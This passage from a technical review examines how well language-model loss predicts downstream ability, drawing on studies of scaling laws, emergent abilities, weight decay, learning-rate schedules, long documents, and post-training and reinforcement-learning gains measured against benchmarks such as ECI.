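The forecast is 17 points too high, and the developer could not have detected the error from the small models' results. The two curves differ by only 0.7 points at a loss of 2.21. With 1,000 questions, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the small models' results fit both curves equally well.

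An error in the predicted loss has a similar effect. If the planned model's loss came out at 2.03 instead of 2.00, its score on the first curve would be 51.6% instead of 62.5%. The same 0.03 error at a loss of 2.21 would change the score by half a point. Where the curve is steepest, each 0.01 nats of loss changes the score by nearly 4 points.

Averaging over many tasks helps because they have different thresholds. While one task is on the steep part of its curve, others are still flat or have already levelled off, so the average changes gradually and some of the errors cancel. This is probably a large part of why Gadre and colleagues could predict the average but not the individual tasks. Their second curve was still harder to fit than the loss curve. It took about 1,000 A100 GPU hours instead of 100, because it needed results from a model with 1.4 billion parameters. It also extrapolated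 less far, to models trained with 20 times the computing power instead of 300 times.

The loss curve is also less reliable far from the data it was fitted to. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, independent fits, each to 128 runs, agreed well near the data but diverged further out, mainly because their estimates of the remaining loss, E in the scaling law, differed. The fits also depended on careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each model size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

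### How many tasks scale predictably?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined all 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had selected 17. They counted a task as predictable if plotting its score against a simple transformation of the loss gave nearly a straight line. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. On the others, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

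Loss may still have been informative on the remaining 61%. Scores that improve in a sudden jump still improve with lower loss, but results from small models can't be used to predict when the jump will come. Some apparent failures also come from testing too narrow a range of models. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a group of models that Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025, but did show one in Gadre and colleagues' models, which covered a wider range of losses.

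Other discrepancies are harder to explain. Gadre and colleagues found that scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction, while Magnusson and colleagues found that they followed a clean curve, although both groups had trained models on some of the same text. Their set-ups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. A curve that fits one laboratory's results may therefore not fit another's, even on nominally the same test.

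The relationship between loss and task performance also depends on the held-out text. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection. They changed the text used to measure loss while the task scores stayed the same. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag score. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at HellaSwag than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the same change of held-out text reversed which training collection looked better.

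These findings come from two existing sets of fairly small models, and Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better methods might overcome the problem. For now, they recommend that researchers check for a predictable curve on each task before relying on one.

### The wrong options

One reason for the irregularity lies in how researchers mark multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation through:

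1. The model gives each option a probability, out of everything it could have written next.
2. The evaluator ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
3. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, which is either right or wrong.

Loss on the right answer is known after the first step, but the other two steps also depend on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and the other three options share the remaining 0.6. The model gets the question right if each of the three has 0.2, but wrong if one of them has nearly all of the 0.6, even though the loss on the right answer is the same in both cases.

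A model can get worse at a question while its loss on the right answer falls. Suppose a small model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.02 and "Sydney" 0.01. A larger model has learned that the answer should be an Australian city, and gives "Canberra" 0.10 and "Sydney" 0.15. Its loss on "Canberra" is 1.6 nats lower, but it now answers "Sydney".

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this matters, using five families of models and 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' results and the computing power used to train them. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with computing power above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling in the second step, the correlation stayed above 0.75 on only 40% of the questions, and converting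 the results to right or wrong reduced the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

These are correlations for single questions, so they don't contradict the smooth curves that other researchers found for whole benchmarks. But Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations don't simply cancel over many questions, because a shift between two wrong options matters only if one of them was close to beating the right answer. They suggest forecasting the probability of every option on every question, though no one had shown that such forecasts would work. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as computing power increases, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones vary by several orders of magnitude.

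### Are sudden abilities real?

The thresholds in Du and colleagues' results relate to an older dispute. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that no one could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Model size proved to be a poor measure of capability. LLaMA-13B, trained on more and better-filtered text, beat GPT-3 on MMLU even though GPT-3 was 13 times as large. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size, so that an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

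Rylan Schaeffer and others had raised a more basic objection in 2023, arguing that the apparent jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, the probabilities of getting each token right multiply, as in the earlier 200-step task. As the probability per token rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 0.6% to 11% to 60%. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a 0.6% success rate has a better than even chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

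Du and colleagues responded by rescoring two of their threshold tasks, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which both change gradually. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. The threshold still appeared with both measures. The Brier score started to fall earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of the four options a probability of 0.25. A model can therefore reach 0.75 just by becoming less confident in its guesses, without learning any of the answers.

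This is a good reply to the claim that all-or-nothing scoring creates every threshold. However, both gradual measures also depend on the wrong options, so the log probability of the right answer could have been rising all along without affecting them. Schaeffer and colleagues later found that it does rise steadily with computing power on most questions. Both sides may therefore be correct, with the probability of the right answer improving gradually and the ability to tell it from plausible wrong answers appearing late.

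A forecaster can use the gradual improvement only if someone measures it and knows how to convert it into a success rate, and that conversion brings back the steep curve from the worked example. Changing the measure also doesn't always reveal gradual improvement. According to Lourie, Hu and Cho, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that some breakthroughs remain "stubbornly emergent". If what matters is whether a model can pass an exam, the jump in its exam results is real even if the underlying probabilities changed smoothly.

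### Weighting the tokens

If the trouble is that loss counts every token equally, an obvious repair is to give more weight to the tokens that matter for a task. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, replace the ordinary average with a weighted one:

C = −(1/N) × [w₁ ln p(t₁) + w₂ ln p(t₂ | t₁) + … + wₙ ln p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

N is the number of characters in the text, which makes models with different tokenizers easier to compare. Each task has its own set of weights, w₁ to wₙ, which the researchers use for every model. An S-shaped curve like the one above then converts C into a predicted score.

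A small language model reads the text, and an extra layer on top of it assigns a weight to each token, so nobody has to choose the weights by hand. The method fits the S-shaped curve to the known scores of many models, adjusts the extra layer to reduce the remaining errors, and repeats both steps. In one example, a puzzle about people swapping coloured balls, the method gave the heaviest weights to tokens that a model could predict only by working out who held which ball.

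Ge and colleagues tried this on more than 50 open models, setting the weights with the smaller models and testing them on the larger ones. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points. BBH is a set of varied reasoning tasks.

| Task | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 15.5 | 3.8 |
| BBH | 24.1 | 4.8 |
| GSM8K | 27.3 | 7.9 |
| C-Eval | 16.3 | 6.1 |
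| HellaSwag | 5.6 | 6.7 |

Weighted loss predicted task performance much better than ordinary loss on every task except HellaSwag, where ordinary loss was already accurate and did slightly better. But the comparison puts ordinary loss at a disadvantage, because about half of the test models were chat or instruction-following versions. Some of the improvement may come from weights that compensate for the effect of post-training on loss. Comparing only base models would have tested this.

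In a second test, Ge and colleagues used two series of their own models, trained on different proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other text. They predicted scores during training with a typical error of about one point. This is encouraging because changes in training data are the usual reason that loss stops tracking ability. However, they set the weights using data that included early snapshots from both series, so the test did not show how well the method predicts scores for entirely new models.

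These results come from only 550 text examples, drawn mostly from the benchmarks themselves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the method works better on some texts than others, and that they tested only six benchmarks with objective answers. The method also needs many models that already have scores on the task, so it can't produce weights for an ability that no one has tested or that every existing model lacks.

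## When do base models with equal loss differ in ability?

Most of the experiments above varied model size or training text. Developers also choose training settings, such as how far to move the parameters at each step. These settings can make two base models with the same held-out loss respond quite differently to fine-tuning.

### Same predictions, different representations

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, gave the first clear demonstration that models with equal loss can differ in ability. They wanted models with the lowest possible loss, so they used artificial text whose entropy they could calculate. They generated this text from a random grammar, a simpler statistical process and an existing language model. Their models filled in hidden words instead of predicting the next word, but log loss works the same way for both tasks.

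The entropy of the grammar's text was 3.196 nats. A model can reach that loss only by predicting the true probabilities, so models with losses close to it make almost the same predictions. Liu and colleagues froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations to test how well those representations revealed a sentence's underlying grammatical structure. Tasks A and B concern different parts of that structure.

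| Model | Loss in nats | Task A | Task B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training meant to spoil the representations | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models have the same design and 235 million parameters. The third, a hypothetical model that uses the correct probabilities as its representation, has the lowest possible loss but did worst on both tasks. How useful a model is for a new task therefore depends partly on how it arrives at its predictions, which log loss doesn't measure.

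Liu and colleagues found the same effect in more ordinary cases, where no one had spoiled the model on purpose. Continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the grammar's text and 4.0 points on the text from the simpler process. Larger models also scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

Their explanation is flatness, meaning that the loss rises little when the parameters change slightly. (The opposite is sharpness.) They measure it by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. If every parameter of a model at a minimum receives a small random change with variance s², the expected loss rises by approximately:

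rise in loss = (s²/2) × trace of the Hessian

The trace was 8.0 for the normal model and 19.3 for the spoiled one, so the same noise would raise the loss about 2.4 times as much in the spoiled model. Liu and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about the shape of the loss, that ordinary training keeps moving the model towards flatter regions even after the loss reaches its minimum.

They also analyse a toy language of matched brackets to show why a flatter model might have better representations. A very small model can fill in a missing bracket by counting the left and right ones, or by combining a large number of random features that happen to give the right answer. Both methods predict perfectly, but counting is the flattest solution, and it also works on a new task with unbalanced strings.

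These results come from simplified text because training on real text until the loss reached its lowest possible value would have taken too much compute. Models trained on real text are further from that value, so two with equal loss can also differ in their predictions.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, usually with a strength of 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied this strength during pretraining and then fine-tuned the resulting models on 12 tasks. They use "plasticity" to mean how well a model learns from further training.

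The clearest case is OLMo-2 1B, an open model design, trained on 210 billion tokens. The last column shows how the three versions rank after fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning problems.

| Weight decay | Loss in nats | Benchmark accuracy before fine-tuning | Rank after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% | 1 |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% | 2 |

Before fine-tuning, the version with a loss of 2.7064 was worse by both measures than the one with a loss of 2.6088, but afterwards it was noticeably better. The two versions differed only in weight decay, so that must have caused the reversal.

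Han and colleagues trained four other groups of models on less text for their size. In all four, a weight decay of 1.0 gave the best reasoning after fine-tuning, but in three of them 0.5 or 0.6 gave the lowest loss. In the fourth group, which had the largest models (4 billion parameters), 1.0 was best for both, although they tried only three settings. Within a group, models with lower loss still tended to do better after fine-tuning.

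The reason for this effect is less certain. Stronger weight decay made information such as a text's topic easier to extract from the model's representations, simplified its attention heads and reduced overfitting to the training text. Any of these changes might help with fine-tuning, but Han and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational. They also suggest that for very large models with long training runs, a much lower loss may matter more than extra plasticity.

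### Longer training

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned snapshots of the open model OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving on benchmarks with more pretraining. But after fine-tuning on examples of helpful conversations, the snapshot from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on the ARC science questions. It performed at the level of a snapshot from 1.5 trillion tokens.

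To find out why, they trained much smaller models and added random noise to the parameters. With more pretraining, the loss without noise fell, but the same amount of noise raised it more. The gains from extra text also shrank until the growing damage from noise outweighed them, so the loss with noise fell at first and then rose. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) had a similar effect.

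A smaller learning rate during fine-tuning can avoid the damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model, at least when it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

The later OLMo-1B snapshot differed in its learning rate as well as in the amount of text, because developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this reduction is what makes models sharper and easier to damage. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, sharpness stayed level until its developers started reducing the learning rate, then rose steeply. Fine-tuning also began to erase more of the model's earlier abilities then. Rofin and colleagues don't claim to have proved causation, and their account can't be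 complete, because Springer and colleagues reduced the learning rate to zero in all their small models and still found that more text made them more fragile.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, some with a constant learning rate and some with various schedules for reducing it.

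| Parameters | Lowest loss with a reduction | Loss at a constant rate | Advantage of the constant rate after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 2.360 | 2.431 | 0.3 points |
| 8 billion | 1.992 | 2.119 | 1.1 points |

The advantage is the difference in average score on three tests between these models and the best of the others. It came from the instruction-following test and from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On MMLU, the third test, the best models with a reduced learning rate were 0.8 to 1.0 points ahead. Overall, the models trained at a constant rate did at least as well despite a clearly higher loss.

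One of the schedules kept the learning rate constant for the first three quarters of training and reduced it only in the last quarter. With 8 billion parameters, this reduction lowered the loss by 0.114 nats, but the average score on seven benchmarks before fine-tuning rose by only 0.8 points. The constant-rate model beat four of the six others on those benchmarks, although it had the highest loss. Reducing the learning rate evidently doesn't bring the same gain in ability as using a larger model, even when the loss falls by a similar amount.

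Yano and colleagues also found that flatter models did better after fine-tuning, but flatness isn't a reliable replacement for loss in every field. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained small models on molecules written as strings of symbols and used the models to predict chemical properties. In one experiment, they froze snapshots of a model and trained a simple predictor on each. On 26 of 36 tasks, snapshots with lower loss tended to give worse predictions. Flatness also failed to predict the results.

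### Confidence and accuracy

The cases so far involve further training or new tasks. Loss can also rank two models wrongly on the very questions it scores, as in the earlier example where overconfidence gave the more accurate model the higher loss. Veličković and colleagues calculated how much accuracy a model must gain to justify being more confident. In their two-answer setting, a model always gives its chosen answer the same probability, c. If it's right in a share a of cases, its loss is:

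L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

Each curve in their plots of equal perplexity connects the combinations of accuracy and confidence that give the same loss. The table gives points on two of these curves, for starting models that are 60% confident. Each entry is the accuracy a more confident model needs to match the starting model's loss.

| Rival's confidence | Starting model 70% accurate | Starting model 90% accurate |
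| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 67% | 77% |
| 80% | 70% | 76% |
| 90% | 76% | 80% |
| 99% | 86% | 88% |

A model that is right 90% of the time but only 60% confident is so underconfident that it has a higher loss than a model that is right 77% of the time and 80% confident.

In this simplified setting, we can fix the problem by adjusting each model's confidence to match its accuracy on separate questions before comparing losses. The more accurate model then always has the lower loss, provided that both beat guessing. Pretraining already does some of this adjustment, because matching confidence to accuracy lowers log loss. The problem should therefore be worst on text unlike the training text, where a model's confidence may no longer match its accuracy.

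Veličković and colleagues tested this with a small transformer trained on strings of at most 16 bits to tell whether each contained an odd or even number of ones. They saved a snapshot every 100 steps and compared loss with F1, a measure of how often the answers were right. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the correlation between loss and F1 was −0.94, so lower loss went with better answers. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was +0.31, and the snapshot with the best answers had one of the highest losses. Transformers are known to do poorly on longer strings in this task, so the result shows that lower loss can fail to track better answers, but not how often this happens in ordinary language.

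### A wrong answer with almost no loss

The same paper proves that a model can get a long answer wrong with almost no effect on its average loss. The proof uses a task in which the model has to copy a string of zeros and ones:

1. Suppose a transformer can copy a string of zeros of any length, and is always confident of the next bit.
2. Take a very long string of zeros and change one of them to a one. Only a tiny fraction of the input has changed.
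3. An earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues (2025) covers transformers with most of the usual ways of representing a token's position. If a small enough fraction of the input changes and the last symbol stays the same, the output probabilities hardly change. The model therefore still writes a zero where the one should be.
4. The copy is now wrong, but only one bit has a high loss. The average divides that loss by the length of the string, so it shrinks towards nothing as the string grows.

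Suppose the model gives 0 a probability of 0.999 at every position. Its loss on the string of zeros is 0.0010 nats per bit. If the string contains a single 1, the loss is 0.0079 for a string of 1,000 bits but only 0.0011 for a string of 100,000 bits, though the copy is still wrong.

Veličković and colleagues saw this pattern in a small transformer and in Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's open models, on strings of up to about 1,000 bits. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

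The theorem proves less than the paper's title might suggest. It guarantees that some bad string exists, but not that anyone will encounter one in practice. It also compares one model's loss on two strings, so it doesn't show that two models with equal loss on a large test set will differ in ability. Most of the effect comes from averaging, as the paper acknowledges. The error would be just as hard to see in the percentage of bits copied correctly, but scoring the whole copy as right or wrong would reveal it.

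### Long documents

Averaging causes a more practical problem with long documents. A model can predict most words from the sentence or two before them, using grammar, common phrases and the current subject. Only a few words depend on a detail from many pages earlier.

A 50,000-token contract might set a deadline near the beginning and repeat it later, with 20 tokens that can be predicted only by remembering it. One model can use the whole contract and gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.9. Another can use only the preceding 2,000 tokens and gives each 0.05. The second model's loss is 2.9 nats higher on each of the 20 tokens, but if the models predict the other tokens equally well, its average loss over the contract is only 0.0012 nats higher. Measuring loss only near the end of the contract wouldn't help much, because most of the words there are also predictable from nearby text.

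According to Veličković and colleagues (2024), *Lost in the Middle* and *RULER* showed that models often fail to retrieve information from a long prompt even when their overall perplexity on the same documents is low. Hu and colleagues (2024) also questioned whether perplexity reflects an understanding of long text. Gelberg and colleagues (2025) later found that perplexity can stay low even when a model has no access to the information it needs.

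Fang and colleagues (2025) attributed the problem to the choice of tokens and proposed LongPPL, a version of perplexity that averages over far fewer tokens. In the contract, averaging over only the 20 tokens would increase the gap between the models from 0.0012 to 2.9 nats. Veličković and colleagues agree that this should reduce the dilution, but argue that the confidence problem would remain. A developer could also test whether a model can find the deadline by asking it for the deadline.

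### How large are the gaps?

Yano and colleagues' results for two model sizes help show how large these differences are. Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, with somewhat more text, lowered the best loss by 0.37 nats. It also raised the best average score before fine-tuning from 59.7% to 67.1%, and the best MMLU score after fine-tuning by 7 points. The constant learning rate raised scores by about 1 point at most, and the extra pretraining of OLMo-1B lowered them by 2 or 3. The 7-point gaps in Liu and colleagues' table come from a model they deliberately made worse.

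A developer who picks the model with much lower loss will rarely end up with the less able one because of these exceptions, at least among models trained on similar text. Long documents are different, since a model that cannot use distant text at all may still have almost the same loss as one that can.

The exceptions look larger when measured in nats. The constant-rate model with 8 billion parameters had a loss 0.127 nats above the best. On the scaling law fitted earlier, a gap that large corresponds to a model with about 40% of the parameters and 40% of the training text, or roughly a sixth of the computing power. This estimate is rough because the scaling law was fitted to different text, but the model's scores show no sign of such a large disadvantage.

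This could matter more for larger models because their losses are closer together. In the earlier example with 70 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in parameters and text lowered the loss by only 0.13 nats, about the same as the difference Yano and colleagues got by changing only the learning rate. None of these experiments used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so the effect of training settings is uncertain for larger ones. If the effect doesn't shrink with size, a gap of 0.1 nats between two large models could come from either a new generation of model or a different learning-rate schedule.

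## How much capability comes from training that log loss does not measure?

Weight decay and learning-rate schedules changed scores by a few points at most. The stages after pretraining change them much more, but base-model loss can't reflect those effects because developers measure it before those stages begin.

### Why the loss doesn't change

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works roughly like this:

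1. The model writes several attempts at each problem, such as a mathematical question or a programming task.
2. A program checks the attempts, for instance by running the code against a set of tests.
3. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and the tokens in failed attempts less likely.
4. The updated model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

None of these steps rewards the model for predicting what people write, so its loss on ordinary text can rise even as it becomes more capable. Suppose 30% of forum replies to some question give the right answer and 70% give the same wrong one. A model that matches these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and has the lowest possible loss, 0.61 nats. If reinforcement learning raises that probability to 0.95, the model answers correctly far more often, but its loss on the forum replies rises to 2.11 nats.

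A model can reason for longer at run time without a change to its parameters. A model that writes out its working can break a problem into steps and catch some of its mistakes. According to *CoScale-RL* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) prolonged a model's reasoning just by appending the word "Wait".

Tools and agent software (the program around a model that lets it take actions) also leave the model's parameters unchanged. Suppose a model fixes a type of bug in 30% of its attempts. If the software can run tests that reliably identify a working fix, and the attempts are independent, the model will succeed within five attempts 83% of the time.

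In practice these gains overlap, because developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length and to use tools. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes this kind of training for two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, reinforcement learning raised the stronger model's score from 58.4 to 72.6, at a cost of $2.6 million, and the weaker model's from 48.7 to 65.7, at a cost of $0.9 million. The weaker model therefore finished well above the stronger one's starting score, without any change in either base model.

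### Same loss, different scores

Kaplan compares the losses of base models with the finished models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The losses and AECI scores below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of his charts by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The last column shows the ECI scores published by Epoch AI, the research institute that created the index.

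| Model | Base-model loss | AECI | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

"Claude 3.6" is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so their losses aren't comparable. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

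o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on AECI with almost the same loss. The Claude models gained 10.5 points in eight months while their loss stayed at 0.279. The first step in that series is uncertain, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude 3.6 runs from 129.9 to 138.7 and so includes the score of its predecessor. The gain by Claude 3.7 is clear.

GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 on Anthropic's version of the index, even though its base model had a loss 0.026 lower than o3's. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026, so GPT-4.5 was more than a year ahead by that measure. Epoch AI's version of the index also puts o3 ahead, and its intervals for the two models are well apart. OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length, as it did o1, but didn't train GPT-4.5 that way. A loss threshold of 0.89 would have flagged GPT-4.5 but not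 o3.

In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Faisal reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

DeepSeek's open models allow a cleaner comparison, because four of them share a base model. Epoch AI gives V3, released in December 2024, a score of 133.1. R1, released a month later and trained to reason at length, scored 139.7. Updated versions of V3 and R1, released in spring 2025, scored 137.1 and 142.0. The scores span almost 9 points, although the base-model loss is by definition the same for all four.

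The effect is larger over a longer period. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though OpenAI's ECI score rose from 126 to 153 in the almost three years between their releases. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and reasoning, except for the larger GPT-4.5. This may be slightly overstated, because the change of tokenizer with GPT-4o could hide some improvement in pretraining. That change doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3, since all three use the new tokenizer.

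The timing of progress across the industry also supports this conclusion, though less precisely. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. However, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Unless that estimated date is wrong, some of the acceleration must have had another cause.

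More recently, loss and capability have improved together. Between Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic's strongest internal model of November 2026, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and AECI rose from 169.9 to 186.3. Pretraining probably accounts for much of the AECI gain, but we can't tell how much from these figures because post-training may also have improved. Even in this period, two Anthropic models with nearly equal losses, 0.238 and 0.237, differed by 3.6 points on AECI, scoring 175.8 and 179.4.

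### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov tried to estimate how quickly models improve when their loss stays the same. The data cover 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The regression has the form:

ECI = a + b × base-model loss + c × release date

The constant b describes how ECI varies with loss among models released at the same time. The constant c is how many ECI points models gain per year at a fixed loss, which Ivanov estimates at 6.9 (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). Loss and release date together account for 90% of the variation in ECI among these models (R² = 0.90).

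The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, and 6.9 is 52% of that, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, adjusting for tokenizers, and the choice of dataset made little difference. Using only one developer's models changed the estimate more, but the error bars still included 52%.

The wide range of sizes helps the regression separate the effect of loss from that of date, since a small recent model can have a higher loss than a large older one. But 19 models is a small sample, and models from the same developer share data and methods, so the sample provides less evidence than 19 unrelated models would.

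The regression can't separate the various causes of the gain at fixed loss. The constant c covers everything that changed over time apart from loss, including:

- more or better reinforcement learning
- longer reasoning at run time
- training on answers written by a stronger model, known as distillation
- pretraining choices that make a base model easier to improve without lowering its loss
- tuning models to do well on the kinds of test that make up ECI.

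Distillation is a particular problem for the interpretation because a small model can acquire abilities that its teacher got from a much better base model, and these would appear in the regression as progress at fixed loss.

The 6.9 comes from all 19 models, but the 13.3 comes from only the best models at each date. Their ratio, 52%, is therefore also not quite a share of progress, and the other 48% doesn't measure what pretraining contributed.

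The estimate leaves out the first big gain from reasoning training, because every model in the sample already had that training. DeepSeek gained 6.6 points on AECI in under a month between V3 and R1, about as much as Ivanov's models gained in a year. OpenAI gained 22 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, over three times the rate in the regression. Progress at fixed loss may come partly in bursts, when developers find a new kind of training. If so, a regression on the 18 months after such a discovery would understate that progress.

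Ivanov is far from certain that the result applies to the best closed models, especially if a cap on loss left post-training and run-time reasoning as the only ways to improve. Developers might then put more effort into those methods and progress faster than the trend, or they might run out of easy gains.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or draw it out?

The strongest defence of loss is compatible with all of these figures. Pachocki argues that the other methods in AI development mostly "harness" intelligence that comes from pretraining. On this view, OpenAI had got more out of o3's base model than out of GPT-4.5's. Loss would be a good guide to the most that those other methods could get out of a model, though a poor guide to what the finished model can do today.

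*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for this view. It compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of the model's k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of which problems the model can solve at all.

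A test with two problems shows how the measures can disagree. The probabilities are invented.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success per attempt, problem A | 5% | 90% |
| Success per attempt, problem B | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 3% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning has made this model 15 times as accurate, but it can no longer solve problem B.

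Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, mostly with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models were ahead when given one attempt per problem, by nearly 30 points in some cases, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt (pass@1) but fell with 256 attempts (pass@256).

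With so many attempts, a model could reach the right answer by guessing. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had answered 25 such problems correctly, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one solution with valid reasoning. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because a program has to pass all its tests.

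They also measured the base model's perplexity on solutions written by the trained model. It was as low as on the more predictable of the base model's own solutions, which suggests that the base model could have written them. This evidence is weaker because it covers only two problems, and because averaging over a whole solution could hide a single crucial step that the base model would almost never take.

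Their distillation experiment counts against treating the base model as a ceiling. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions beat its own base model at every value of k, so post-training on solutions from a better teacher can take a model beyond what it could reach by itself. A developer with one very strong model can use it to improve others whose base-model loss is much higher.

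### Replies to the pass@k evidence

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods. They leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do, and they suggest that better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might help. Their models were small and their training runs short compared with those used for o3.

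Other experiments have given mixed answers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning combines existing skills into new ones. Sun and colleagues (2025) saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) directly opposes Yue and colleagues. It argues that training on problems in a planned order, or curriculum, can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

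Shen and colleagues trained small models on chess. Each position has a limited number of legal moves, so they could calculate the probability of every move before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This helps explain why pass@1 rose steadily while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models.

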